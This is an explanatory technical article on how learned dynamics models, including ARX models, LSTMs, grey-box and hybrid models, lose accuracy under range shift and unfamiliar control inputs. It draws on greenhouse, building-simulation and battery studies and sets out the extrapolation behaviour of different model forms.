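# How learned dynamics models fail outside their training range and under unfamiliar control inputs

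## What a learned dynamics model is and how its use can differ from its training

A dynamics model is a rule for calculating how a physical system changes over time. For example, a model of a heated room can use the current temperature and the heater's power to calculate the temperature a few minutes later. A learned dynamics model gets all or part of its rule from recorded data. Engineers log the system's behavior and the commands it received, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in the model until its output matches the log. Engineers use these models to plan the heating of buildings, simulate robot arms and test controllers before connecting them to real equipment. The models often lose accuracy when the system runs hotter than it did during the recording, or when a controller switches the heater on and off in an unfamiliar pattern.

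### State, control input and sampling step

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with whatever acts on the system from then on, determines what happens next. A control input is a command sent to an actuator, such as heater power or a fan switch. Most learned models advance in fixed sampling steps, which need to be shorter for faster systems. Strasser, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) sampled a pneumatic valve every 40 microseconds in *Comparison of neural network training strategies for the simulation of dynamical systems*. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) took one reading a minute from a miniature greenhouse, a slow system, in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*.

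In general form, as Gaikwad, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Building Thermal Dynamics Models and Estimation Methods for Grid-Edge Applications*, write it for buildings, the model is

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), w(t); θ)

Here x is the state, u the control input, and w the disturbances, which are influences that nobody controls, such as sunshine and outdoor temperature. θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

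A heated box makes the simplest useful case. Let x be the deviation of its air temperature, in °C, from a resting temperature, and let u be the deviation of heater power from the setting that maintains this temperature. One unit of u adds 1 °C per step. Then

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t)

The box keeps nine tenths of its deviation at each step and loses the rest through the walls. If it starts at rest, with x = 0, and the heater is held at u = 1, x is 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 after one step, 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 after two, and 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71 after three. It rises more slowly with each step and levels off at 10, where the heat lost in a step equals the heat added. If the heater then returns to u = 0, x falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29 over the next three steps.

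### Two learned models: ARX and LSTM

The box equation is a very small ARX (autoregressive with exogenous inputs) model. An ARX model predicts the next output as a weighted sum of past outputs and past inputs.

x(t+1) = a₁x(t) + a₂x(t−1) + … + aₙx(t−n+1) + b₁u(t) + b₂u(t−1) + … + bₘu(t−m+1)

The weights a₁ to aₙ apply to the last n temperatures and the weights b₁ to bₘ to the last m commands. A system with a heater and a fan has a separate set of b weights for each. The model includes older values because sensors seldom capture the whole state. For example, the walls of a real box store heat that no thermometer measures, but recent air temperatures partly reflect it. Fitting the model is simple. The usual method, which *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured outputs.

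An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, also works from recent temperatures and commands, but it carries an internal memory from step to step and can represent effects that a weighted sum cannot. Six equations define it, where z(t) is the list of measurements and commands at step t, and [h(t−1), z(t)] is the lists h(t−1) and z(t) joined into one. Training sets the weights W₁ to W₄ and the offsets b₁ to b₄. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

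| Equation | What the line does |
|---|---|
| f(t) = σ(W₁[h(t−1), z(t)] + b₁) | Forget gate: sets the fraction of each stored value to keep |
| i(t) = σ(W₂[h(t−1), z(t)] + b₂) | Input gate: sets the fraction of each new value to add |
| g(t) = tanh(W₃[h(t−1), z(t)] + b₃) | Computes the candidate new values |
| c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t) | Cell state: the memory, made of what remains of the old plus what enters of the new |
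| o(t) = σ(W₄[h(t−1), z(t)] + b₄) | Output gate: sets how much of the memory to pass on |
| h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) | Hidden state: the part of the memory passed on, to the output and to the next step |

A final weighted sum turns h(t) into a temperature. The fourth line has the same form as the heated-box equation. With the forget gate at 0.9, a stored value shrinks by a tenth at each step while new input is added. Unlike the constant 0.9 in the box, an LSTM's gates change with the data. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) dates the addition of the forget gate to 2000; the original design carried over the old memory in full. The last line keeps every entry of h(t) between −1 and 1, which limits how high the network's predictions can go.

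ARX models and LSTMs are purely learned, or black-box, models, whose equations contain no physics of the particular system. A physics-based model calculates the next state from laws such as the conservation of energy, with constants known in advance. A grey-box model keeps the physical equations but fits a few of the constants to data. Grey-box models of buildings often represent the building as an electrical circuit. *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing* (2026) explains that the capacitors represent the parts that store heat and the resistors represent the parts that impede its flow. A hybrid model combines physical equations with a learned component, for example a heat balance with a neural network that supplies a correction.

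Writers use the term "grey-box" differently. *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction* (2026) counts grey-box models as hybrids, while Gaikwad and colleagues apply the term to a regression that is effectively an ARX model, though they don't call it one. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) grade models by shade, from snow-white to pit-black, without drawing sharp boundaries between types.

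### One-step and free-running prediction

In one-step prediction, a model predicts the next state, always from measured past states. In free-running prediction, it receives measurements only at the start and then uses its own outputs in their place. Model predictive control depends on free-running prediction. The controller uses the model to find the best input sequence over a short horizon, applies the first input, and repeats the search at the next step.

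Suppose training produced a slightly wrong model of the box, with 0.8 where the true value is 0.9. The box is at x = 10 and the heater is set to u = 0.

| Step | Real value | One-step prediction | Free-running prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 7.20 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 6.48 | 5.12 |

Each prediction in the one-step column starts from the real temperature at the previous step, so its error stays near 1 °C. The predictions in the free-running column build on earlier predictions, so errors carry forward, and by the third step the predicted temperature is 2.17 °C too low.

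Two averages summarise such errors. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. It is 0.90 °C for the one-step column and 1.62 °C for the free-running one. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. It is 0.91 °C and 1.69 °C for the same columns. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, shows that RMSE suits errors that follow a normal distribution, while MAE suits errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more frequent extremes. An MAE from one experiment cannot be compared directly with an RMSE from another.

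Low one-step error is weak evidence of a good model. If the sampling step is short, the next temperature nearly equals the present one. Schoukens and Ljung note that even a very simple linear model will then often predict well one step ahead, but may still fail completely as a simulation. For that reason, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Change*, score their building models against a naive forecast that repeats the last measured temperature. *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) trained a small neural network on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft. The training error fell steadily, but the error of the free-running simulation quickly grew.

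### Range shift and input-pattern shift

A system's operating range is the span of values that its variables take. Range shift means using a model at values outside those in its training data. Input-pattern shift means using it with control sequences whose timing, frequency or combinations differ from those in training, even if every individual value is within the training range.

The heated box can show range shift and unfamiliar control inputs separately. In one training log, the heater stays at u = 1 for many steps, then at u = 0 for many steps, and so on, so x wanders between 0 and 10. Running the same schedule on a box that has stood in the sun and starts at x = 20 produces range shift alone. The commands match the log, but the first temperatures, 20, 19 and 18.1, are outside its range. Starting the box at x = 5 and alternating the heater between on and off at every step makes only the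 sequence of inputs unfamiliar. The temperature settles between about 4.7 and 5.3, well inside the log's range, and both heater settings are familiar, but the log never contained such rapid switching. A model that has learned the true equation will predict both cases correctly, but one that fits the log in some other way may not.

In practice the two often occur together, because a new input pattern can push the system to new values. If the model is instead trained on the rapid switching and the heater is then held at u = 1, no command is new, but the temperature climbs from about 5 to 10. Schoukens and Ljung measured this effect on a Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system whose restoring force is not proportional to its displacement. They used two test signals with almost the same peak amplitude and the same frequency content. One resembled the training signal, while the other was a sweep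 that drove the oscillator over a much larger region of states. The model's errors were far larger in the part of that region that the training signal had never reached. Some tests in the greenhouse experiment also changed temperatures and control patterns at the same time.

Gaikwad and colleagues came closer to testing the pattern alone. They fitted a regression model to a summer of simulated data from a house and from a small office, then tested it on the first week of September. It predicted very well one step ahead, and just as well when free-running with the recorded inputs. They then let a simple thermostat, set to 22 °C with a margin of 1 °C, choose the inputs, and the simulated temperature failed to follow the thermostat in either building. They had no reference temperatures under the new thermostat, so there is no error figure for this result. They blame the regression's lack of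 physical structure, but most of their circuit-based models failed the same test, so structure cannot be the whole explanation. The original data contained only the inputs an ordinary controller chose, and so lacked excitation, the variety in control inputs that determines what a model can learn from a data set.

### When the system itself changes

A worn fan or an opened window changes the system itself. Opening a window in the heated box, for example, might reduce the fraction of warmth it keeps from 0.9 to 0.8. At x = 10 with u = 1, the next temperature would then be 9 instead of 10. A model trained on the old log would still predict 10, even though the state and command are both familiar, and more data from the closed box would not correct the error.

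Raisch and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They use "feature drift" for a change in the inputs a model receives, as when a model fitted in winter runs in summer, and "concept drift" for a lasting change in how the output depends on the inputs, as after a retrofit. The distinction depends partly on which inputs the model receives. They class a change of occupants as concept drift, although the walls stay the same, because the new residents open windows and give off heat in ways that the model has no input for. If the model had input from a window sensor, an unusual habit of airing the rooms would be an input-pattern shift instead.

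### Inside the range is not the same as near the data

When a model has several input variables, each can be within its training range while the combination is new. Suppose the log of the box contains only settled periods, in which either x = 0 with u = 0 or x = 10 with u = 1. If someone then turns the heater off at x = 10, both values are in range, but the pair (10, 0) has never occurred. The rules x(t+1) = x(t) and x(t+1) = 10u(t) both fit this log perfectly, so training on it can't distinguish between them. For the step after switch-off, the first rule predicts 10 and the second predicts 0, while the true value is 9.

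Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, describe several ways to draw a boundary around training data. The loosest accepts everything between the minimum and maximum of each variable. The convex hull is tighter. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. The pair (10, 0) passes the min–max test but lies outside the hull, which for this log is just the line from (0, 0) to (10, 1). The hull can also contain regions without data, a weakness that *Everything all at once* (2025) notes in a study of environmental exposures. The point (5, 0.5), the heater at half power, lies on the line but has no data nearby. A linear model fitted to the two ends will happen to be correct there, but a flexible network has no data to constrain its prediction at that point.

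The hull test also becomes too strict as the number of variables grows, and a model that uses past readings has many. The greenhouse LSTM took in ten steps of temperature, heater and fan, or thirty numbers for each prediction. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reduced images of handwritten digits to short lists of numbers and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of 50,000 training images. With ten numbers per image 83% did, with twenty 12%, and with thirty practically none. The decline is probably gentler for the greenhouse, because successive temperatures resemble one another and so its thirty readings vary less independently than thirty numbers from such images. Still, networks often predict well outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside it is a poor guide to accuracy.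 Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes their picture of networks as always extrapolating but agrees that the hull is the wrong test, because measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better.

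## How much accuracy models lost when the range or the control pattern changed

Rasheed and colleagues compared four temperature models in their miniature greenhouse, first with training data that covered the test temperatures and then with data that did not reach them. All the models that had learned from data were less accurate in the second case. Several other things probably changed along with the range, so the loss of accuracy may not be due to the range alone. A building simulation and a set of battery tests come closer to changing one thing at a time.

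### The greenhouse and its four models

The greenhouse is a closed box measuring 50 × 50 × 60 cm, with polycarbonate walls, a 100 W ceramic heater and fans that can move 68 m³ of air an hour. The box holds 0.15 m³, so at that rate the fans replace its air about every eight seconds. Heater power can change in steps of 5%, but the fans are either on or off. A plant grows in the box, and its slow changes add some natural variation to the data.

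Rasheed and colleagues ran predefined heater and fan sequences and recorded the air temperature. The 15 resulting series averaged 212 minutes, or about 53 hours in total. They trained on the first 80% of the data, validated on the last 20%, and made separate recordings for testing.

Two of the models, an ARX model and an LSTM, took the last ten temperatures and commands as input. The third was a physics-based model with no training, and the fourth was a hybrid in which a small neural network corrected the physics-based model. The tests used free-running prediction, and the models received the heater and fan commands for the whole test.

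The physics-based model balances the heat from the heater against the heat the fans remove. It assumes that no heat escapes through the walls and that only the air stores heat. Under these large simplifications, 100 W would warm 0.15 m³ of air by about 33 °C a minute with the fans off. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), a companion paper on the same greenhouse, gives an example in which the hybrid model predicted a rise of only 2 °C after ten minutes at full power.

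### Results in the six scenarios

Rasheed and colleagues ran six test scenarios. In the first three, which they call interpolation, the training data reached 36.9 °C and covered all the test temperatures. In the other three, which they call extrapolation, the training data stopped at 29.7 °C. Their bar charts show the errors without printed values, so the table describes the results in words.

| Scenario | Training range (°C) | Test range (°C) | Excess over training limit (°C) | Control pattern and result |
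|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8–36.9 | 25.5–30.3 | None | Heater on much of the time, fans used often. The LSTM and the hybrid followed the measured temperature closely. |
| 2 | 21.8–36.9 | 25.4–30.0 | None | Fewer but longer heating periods, less use of the fans. All models except the physics-based one stayed accurate. |
| 3 | 21.8–36.9 | 25.0–33.3 | None | Heater and fans switched on and off intermittently. The temperature fluctuated more and was harder to predict, above all for the physics-based model. |
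| 4 | 21.8–29.7 | 25.5–30.3 | 0.6 | Inputs similar to those in the interpolation tests. The LSTM and the hybrid followed fairly well but missed part of the delayed response, especially during cooling. |
| 5 | 21.8–29.7 | 25.4–30.0 | 0.3 | Sparse heating, with the heater off for long periods. The errors of the LSTM and the hybrid rose most sharply here, and the ARX model did worse than in Scenario 4. |
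| 6 | 21.8–29.7 | 25.0–33.3 | 3.6 | A wider variety of inputs. The models did slightly better than in Scenario 5, although the temperature went much further beyond the limit. |

The mean absolute error of the ARX model, the LSTM and the hybrid rose in all three extrapolation scenarios. The physics-based model's error stayed high and about the same. That model learns nothing from the training data, so a change in the data cannot affect it, and its stable error is not evidence of robustness.

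Rasheed and colleagues rank the models more firmly in their conclusion than their results support. They conclude that the hybrid was the most accurate overall, with a modest but consistent lead over the LSTM. In their results, however, they report that the LSTM was more accurate in all the interpolation scenarios, and that the hybrid was ahead only "in certain cases" of extrapolation. They also warn that the temperature sensor's uncertainty of ±0.5 °C makes it difficult to call any one controller superior. The same sensor supplied the data for the model comparison, so the hybrid's modest lead deserves the same caution.

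The hybrid also received the temperature of the room around the box, which the LSTM and the ARX model did not. Room temperature affects how fast the box cools, so where the hybrid did better, its advantage may have come from this extra input as well as from the physics in its equations.

### Temperature alone does not explain the greenhouse errors

Exceeding the temperature limit probably did not cause most of the loss in accuracy. Error rose most sharply in Scenario 5, where the test exceeded the limit by only 0.3 °C. In Scenario 6, the excess was twelve times as large, but the models did slightly better.

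An excess of 0.3 °C is also smaller than the sensor's uncertainty. A constant sensor error would matter little, because it would affect training and test readings equally. But if the readings scatter or drift, the hottest moments of Scenario 5 may not have been hotter than the training data. In either case, nearly all of the test was within the training range, since only the top 0.3 °C of the 4.6 °C span was new.

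Rasheed and colleagues also suggest that the errors in Scenario 5 came partly from control patterns that were rare in the training data, particularly long periods without heating. This change in control patterns fits the order of the results better than temperature does.

The test ranges complicate this explanation, because those in Scenarios 1, 2 and 3 match those in Scenarios 4, 5 and 6, respectively, to a tenth of a degree. The paper mentions six test datasets, but the simplest explanation is that both groups used the same three recordings. The physics-based model's unchanged error also supports this. If so, the sparse heating in Scenario 5 was also present in Scenario 2, where the LSTM and the hybrid predicted it well. Sparse heating would then have been difficult only when the models had a narrower set of training data.

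Leaving the hottest recordings out of the training data probably also removed many of the longest heating periods and the longest periods with the heater off, because a box reaches 35 °C only after a lot of heating and then takes a long time to cool. The models also had less training data, unless Rasheed and colleagues replaced those recordings with others, which they don't mention. Because the temperature range, the input pattern and probably the amount of training data all changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each affected accuracy.

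One example in the companion paper suggests that periods without heating may have been a weak point. The box was at 27 °C, the room was at 23 °C, and the heater and fans were off. The LSTM predicted that the box would cool to 26.8 °C by the end of the prediction, while the hybrid predicted that it would warm to 27.6 °C. There is no measured temperature to show which was right, and a heater that is still hot can warm the air for a while after it switches off. But the hybrid's neural network uses only the present conditions, not past commands, so at the same temperatures it gives the same correction whether the heater switched off just now or an hour ago.

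### A new heating schedule in simulated buildings

In *A comparison between grey-box models and neural networks* (*Journal of Building Engineering*, 2024), Vivian, Prataviera and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the heating schedule during the test. The University of Padua's repository holds a manuscript version.

The researchers simulated a single-storey building in Piacenza, in northern Italy, with EnergyPlus, a program that calculates a building's heat flows in detail. They tested five alternative constructions, two lightweight ones made of insulated panels and three heavyweight ones made mainly of brick and concrete. Heavyweight buildings store more heat, so they warm up and cool down more slowly.

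In the winter training data, the thermostat's target was 20 °C from 07:00 to 23:00 and 17 °C at night. The modified schedule lowered it to 19 °C between 12:00 and 14:00. In summer the targets were 25 °C by day and 27 °C at night, and the modified schedule raised the midday target to 26 °C. In both seasons the new target lay between two familiar ones, so the change was mainly an input-pattern shift. The models' inputs included the heating or cooling power, the weather and the heat given off by people and appliances, but not the target. The new schedule therefore appeared in the inputs as a change in the timing of heating or cooling around midday.

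Vivian and colleagues tested an LSTM and three circuit-based grey-box models, which had one, two and three capacitances respectively. The three-capacitance model had separate heat stores for the building's main mass, light parts such as furniture, and the indoor air. The researchers trained the LSTM on 14, 24 or 34 days of data and the grey-box models on 3, 5 or 7 days, because a preliminary analysis showed that the two types of model needed different amounts. Each model then predicted the next one or two days.

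The table gives the average RMSE for heavyweight buildings in winter, where the LSTM's error rose the most.

| Model | Usual schedule | With midday setback |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.34 °C | 1.34 °C |
| Three-capacitance grey-box model | 0.38 °C | 0.48 °C |

The LSTM and the grey-box model were about equally accurate on the usual schedule. With the midday setback, the LSTM's error roughly quadrupled, while the grey-box model's rose by about a quarter. For the other combinations of building type and season, the LSTM's average error rose to between 0.9 and 1.1 °C. The grey-box models with one and two capacitances behaved much like the three-capacitance model.

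In the abstract, Vivian and colleagues describe "a significant drop in the root mean square error" of the LSTM when the schedule changes, which would mean that its predictions improved. They presumably meant a drop in accuracy, because the results show a clear rise in the error.

The LSTM's errors probably did not come from a lack of training days. On the usual schedule, the length of the training period made little difference except for lightweight buildings in winter. In that case, the average RMSE was 0.75 °C after 14 days of training, 0.49 °C after 24 and 0.70 °C after 34, so more data did not reliably help even there. Each extra day repeated the same schedule and so added little excitation. The data contained many mornings when the heating raised the temperature, but no day when the heating paused at noon.

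The study's limitations probably favor the grey-box models. Vivian and colleagues tested the new schedule only in simulation, where EnergyPlus generated the "real" temperatures from heat-balance equations similar in kind to those in the grey-box models. The models also received exact values for the heat given off by people and appliances. In tests with measurements from the actual building, the LSTM and the three-capacitance model were almost equal, with average errors of 0.51 and 0.50 °C, but each test covered only a day or two and included no change of schedule. The grey-box models also lost accuracy in a way that RMSE doesn't fully capture. In heavyweight buildings in winter their R² fell, so the shape of the predicted temperature curve matched the simulated one less well.

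These results seem to conflict with those of Gaikwad and colleagues, in which most circuit-based models failed under a new thermostat, but the two tests set the heating power differently. Gaikwad and colleagues let the thermostat react to each model's predictions, so a wrong temperature could lead to a wrong heating command and then to further error. Vivian and colleagues took the heating power from the EnergyPlus simulation, so it stayed correct even when a model's predicted temperature was wrong.

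The LSTM may have failed because it had no examples of the new schedule, or because a network of this kind cannot represent the building's response well. *Enhanced Transformer architecture for in-context learning of dynamical systems* (2024) supports the first explanation, though with a different kind of network. Its transformer receives a long record of an unfamiliar system's inputs and outputs and predicts how that system will respond next. In a test on 256 systems, the input signal switched between two levels at irregular times, unlike the signals in training. The RMSE was 0.309, about 2.4 times the error of about 0.13 on the familiar kind of signal. About two hours of further training on the new signal reduced the RMSE to 0.106, close to the noise level of 0.1. This was below the original error on familiar signals, so the new signal was not inherently harder to predict.

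### Colder batteries and unfamiliar drive cycles

Battery data make it easier to separate the two shifts, because a laboratory can run the same drive cycle at several temperatures. A drive cycle is a standard driving pattern, such as city traffic, that determines how much current the battery must supply at each moment. In *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction*, de Lima and Raggi (2026) trained three models on one city cycle, UDDS, at 25 °C. They then tested the models without retraining, first on UDDS at lower temperatures and then on three other cycles at 25 °C.

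The three models predict a lithium-ion cell's voltage from its current, temperature and state of charge, which is the fraction of its usable charge that remains. The first is a simple electrical circuit with nine fitted parameters, the second is an LSTM with about 13,000, and the third is a hybrid that adds a small neural network to the circuit. The table gives each model's mean absolute error in millivolts for a cell with a nominal voltage of 3.6 V. The values for the LSTM and the hybrid are from each model's best training run.

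| Test | Circuit | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDS at 25 °C, last part of the discharge | 128.0 | 62.7 | 38.9 |
| UDDS at 10 °C | 40.7 | 36.0 | 23.8 |
| UDDS at 0 °C | 64.1 | 66.7 | 49.4 |
| UDDS at −10 °C | 103.9 | 110.3 | 93.6 |
| UDDS at −20 °C | 182.9 | 193.5 | 173.6 |
| US06 at 25 °C, the most abrupt changes in current | 48.3 | 47.7 | 26.1 |
| LA92 at 25 °C, city and highway driving | 29.9 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
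| HWFET at 25 °C, comparatively smooth | 61.3 | 51.9 | 40.7 |

The first row is a poor baseline for error under familiar conditions because its test data fell outside the training range. De Lima and Raggi trained the models on the first 80% of the discharge and tested them on the last 20%. During training the state of charge fell from 100% to about 21%, so the cell was emptier in this test than at any time in training. This explains how all three models could have smaller errors at 10 °C, on a complete discharge, than at their training temperature. Those smaller errors contradict the description of the results as a steady worsening away from 25 °C.

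Comparing the cold tests with one another avoids this problem. From 10 °C to −20 °C, the circuit's error grew by a factor of 4.5, the LSTM's by 5.4 and the hybrid's by 7.3. The hybrid was still the most accurate at every temperature, but its error went from 34% lower than the LSTM's at 10 °C to 10% lower at −20 °C. The simple circuit also became more accurate than the LSTM at 0 °C and below.

The LSTM's error was between 19 and 52 mV on the three new drive cycles, compared with 193 mV at −20 °C. This doesn't show that range shift is generally worse than input-pattern shift, because the two can't be measured on a common scale. A drop of 45 °C is an extreme change for a battery, while the new cycles still represent ordinary driving.

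The colder recordings probably differ from the training data in current pattern as well as temperature, so they don't fully separate the two effects. *Analysis of NARXNN for State of Charge Estimation for Li-ion Batteries* (2020), which uses the same battery data, explains that charging the cell is safe only above 10 °C. The recordings at 25 °C include regenerative braking, in which the motor briefly charges the battery, but the colder ones probably lack these charging pulses.

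De Lima and Raggi set the state of charge to 1 at the start of each recording and 0 at the end. A cold cell usually delivers less charge before it reaches its voltage limit, so a value of 0.5 can stand for different amounts of remaining charge at 25 °C and −20 °C. The calculation also uses the total charge delivered by the end of the recording, which would be unknown while a car is being driven. When they added random errors of about five percentage points to the state of charge, the hybrid's error rose from 38.9 to 46.2 mV and the LSTM's from 62.7 to only 65.2 mV.

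The drive-cycle tests kept the temperature at 25 °C but changed both the size and the timing of the currents. Stronger currents alone cannot explain the errors, because all three models did worst on HWFET, the smoothest of the new cycles, and better on US06, which has the most abrupt swings in current.

### A two-by-two experiment

*A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems* (2025) offers a useful precedent for separating the effects of range and pattern. It studies systems whose response depends on how they reached their present state. One test replaces the training signal with a different type of signal, which mainly changes the pattern. Another keeps the type of signal and all other settings the same but makes the signal 1.5 times as strong, which mainly changes the range.

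An experiment on the greenhouse could extend this idea to four combinations of temperature range and heater schedule. The models would train on temperatures up to about 29.7 °C and one type of heater schedule, such as alternating long periods on and off.

| | Familiar control pattern | New control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar temperatures** | A: the baseline | B: input-pattern shift alone |
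| **New temperatures** | C: range shift alone | D: both shifts together |

For test B, the experimenters could switch the heater every few minutes while keeping its average power the same, then check the recording to confirm that the temperature stayed within the training range. For test C, they could heat the room by several degrees and repeat a sequence of heater and fan commands familiar to every model, so that only the temperatures would be new. The hybrid also uses room temperature as an input, so that input would have a new value. In tests C and D, most readings should exceed the training limit by at least 3 °C, so that the sensor's uncertainty of 0.5 °C has little effect on the result.

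Some test recordings are harder to predict than others, whatever the training data contained. To account for this, the experimenters could train four versions of each model, one on each combination in the table, each with the same number of minutes of training data. They could then test every version on every type of recording. Each recording would be familiar to one version and unfamiliar to the others, so the difference in their errors would show the effect of the training data.

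The experiment would also need repetition. De Lima and Raggi trained their LSTM 30 times from different random starting values, and the standard deviation of its error was about 6% of the average, so a small difference between two single runs could be chance. Recording the four types of test in random order over several days would keep the plant's growth from affecting one type more than another.

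Rasheed and colleagues could test the effect of the amount of data without new recordings by retraining the models on a random selection from their full training data, with the same number of minutes as the narrower set. If the errors rose as much as they did in Scenarios 4 to 6, a shortage of data would be enough to explain the loss of accuracy. If the errors stayed low, the cause would have to be something the narrower set lacked, such as high temperatures or long heating periods.

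Suppose that a model's mean absolute error was 0.3 °C in test A, 0.9 °C in B, 0.5 °C in C and 1.6 °C in D (these numbers are invented). The new pattern alone would add 0.6 °C (B minus A) and the new range alone 0.2 °C (C minus A). If the two effects added up, the error in D would be 1.1 °C. The remaining 0.5 °C would be an interaction, an extra error that appears only when both change at once. If the interaction is large, separate tests of range and pattern underestimate the errors in practice, where the two often change together.

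## What each kind of model predicts beyond the values it was trained on

In test C of the proposed greenhouse experiment, only the temperature would be new. A model's accuracy in such a test depends largely on its mathematical form, because it continues to apply the same formula beyond the range of its training data. Different formulas can match the same data and disagree elsewhere, as the two rules fitted to the heated box's log did.

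### A fan that removes a fifth of the excess heat

Suppose a fan blows room air through a warm box. At each step it removes 20% of the excess, the difference between the temperature of the box and that of the room. To keep the example simple, assume that the excess stays constant while the fan is off. If x is the excess and v is the fan command (1 for on, 0 for off), the true rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.2 v(t) x(t)

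An ARX model cannot represent this rule, because it adds up weighted inputs and never multiplies one by another. If the log contains only excesses near 5 °C, the fan lowers the temperature by about 1.0 °C every time it runs, and the fit gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.0 v(t)

At an excess of 4.5 to 5.5 °C, the true drop is 0.9 to 1.1 °C, so this rule is wrong by at most 0.1 °C, less than the uncertainty of the greenhouse sensor. At an excess of 12 °C, the true drop is 2.4 °C, but the model still predicts 1.0 °C. The table shows a free-running prediction that starts from an excess of 12 °C with the fan on.

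| Step | True excess (°C) | ARX prediction (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.60 | 11.00 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 7.68 | 10.00 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 9.00 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 4.92 | 8.00 | 3.08 |

The model is also wrong below its training range. It subtracts one degree per step, so it predicts room temperature after 12 steps, when the true temperature is still 0.8 °C above that. It then predicts temperatures below room temperature, which a fan blowing room air cannot produce.

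Adding the product v(t)x(t) as an input would give the model the right form, but the training data would also need to cover a range of excesses. Near 5 °C, a fixed drop of 1.0 °C and a proportional drop of 20% are almost the same, so how training divided the effect between the two terms would depend largely on sensor noise. In a log with excesses from 2 to 8 °C, the true drop would vary from 0.4 to 1.6 °C, which would allow training to separate the two terms.

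### Six models of the same spring

More flexible models can fit almost any curve within the training range, but their predictions outside it can be very different. For example, a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches might have a restoring force of y + y³, where y is the displacement from rest in arbitrary units. Suppose six models are trained on accurate data for y between −1 and 1, where the force runs from −2 to 2. At y = 2, the true force is 10.

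| Model | Prediction at y = 2 | Behavior further out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.2 | Continues with a slope of 1.6 |
| Cubic polynomial | 10 | Continues as a cubic |
| ReLU network | About 6, if it keeps the spring's slope at y = 1 | Continues as a straight line |
| Tanh network | Depends on the trained weights | Levels off |
| Gaussian process with the most common settings | Depends on its length scale | Returns to a preset average, here 0 |
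| Decision tree | Just under 2 | Stays constant |

The least-squares fit gives the linear model a slope of 1.6, between the spring's slope of 1 at rest and its slope of 4 at the edge of the training data. The model's error is moderate inside that range and grows with the cube of the displacement outside it.

A polynomial's highest power dominates far from the data. With exact data and the right degree, as here, the prediction is perfect. Otherwise, small errors in the fit can grow quickly outside the training range, and faster at higher degrees. Suppose the true and fitted curves are polynomials of the same degree that differ by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1. At y = 1.5 they can differ by as much as 0.09 for degree 3, 0.6 for degree 5 and 76 for degree 10.

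A decision tree splits the input range into intervals with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether y is above 0.9, and predicts the average training output in each interval. Every y above the highest threshold therefore gets the same prediction. Random forests average many trees, so their predictions are also constant above their highest threshold. In a dynamics model, a tree that predicts the next temperature can never exceed the hottest reading in its training data, but a tree that predicts the change in temperature can add the same rise at every step without limit.

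A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. The most common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs and ℓ is a length scale, usually fitted to the data. At a distance of three length scales, the similarity is 0.011. Far from all the data it is close to zero, and the prediction returns to its preset average. For the spring, the predicted force therefore approaches zero as the spring stretches beyond the training range. Other measures of similarity give other predictions, including straight lines and repeating waves.

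A tanh network sums many tanh functions that each level off, so its output levels off too, much like an LSTM's.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

The ReLU function returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit applies this function to a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset, so its output is flat on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. The network adds up the units' outputs, with a weight on each. A straight path away from the origin crosses each unit's threshold at most once, and after the last crossing the network's output follows a straight line.

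This argument does not say how far away the last crossing is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output approaches a straight line quickly. Let f be the network, v a direction from the origin and t the distance traveled along it. For any further step h, as t grows,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β h

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the network's actual slope and β shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t.

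The proof applies to a network with one hidden layer, trained to minimize squared error under idealized conditions known as the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, its initial weights are random with a particular scaling, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths and training settings, and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

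As the theorem suggests, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has kinks but increases linearly in every direction from the origin.

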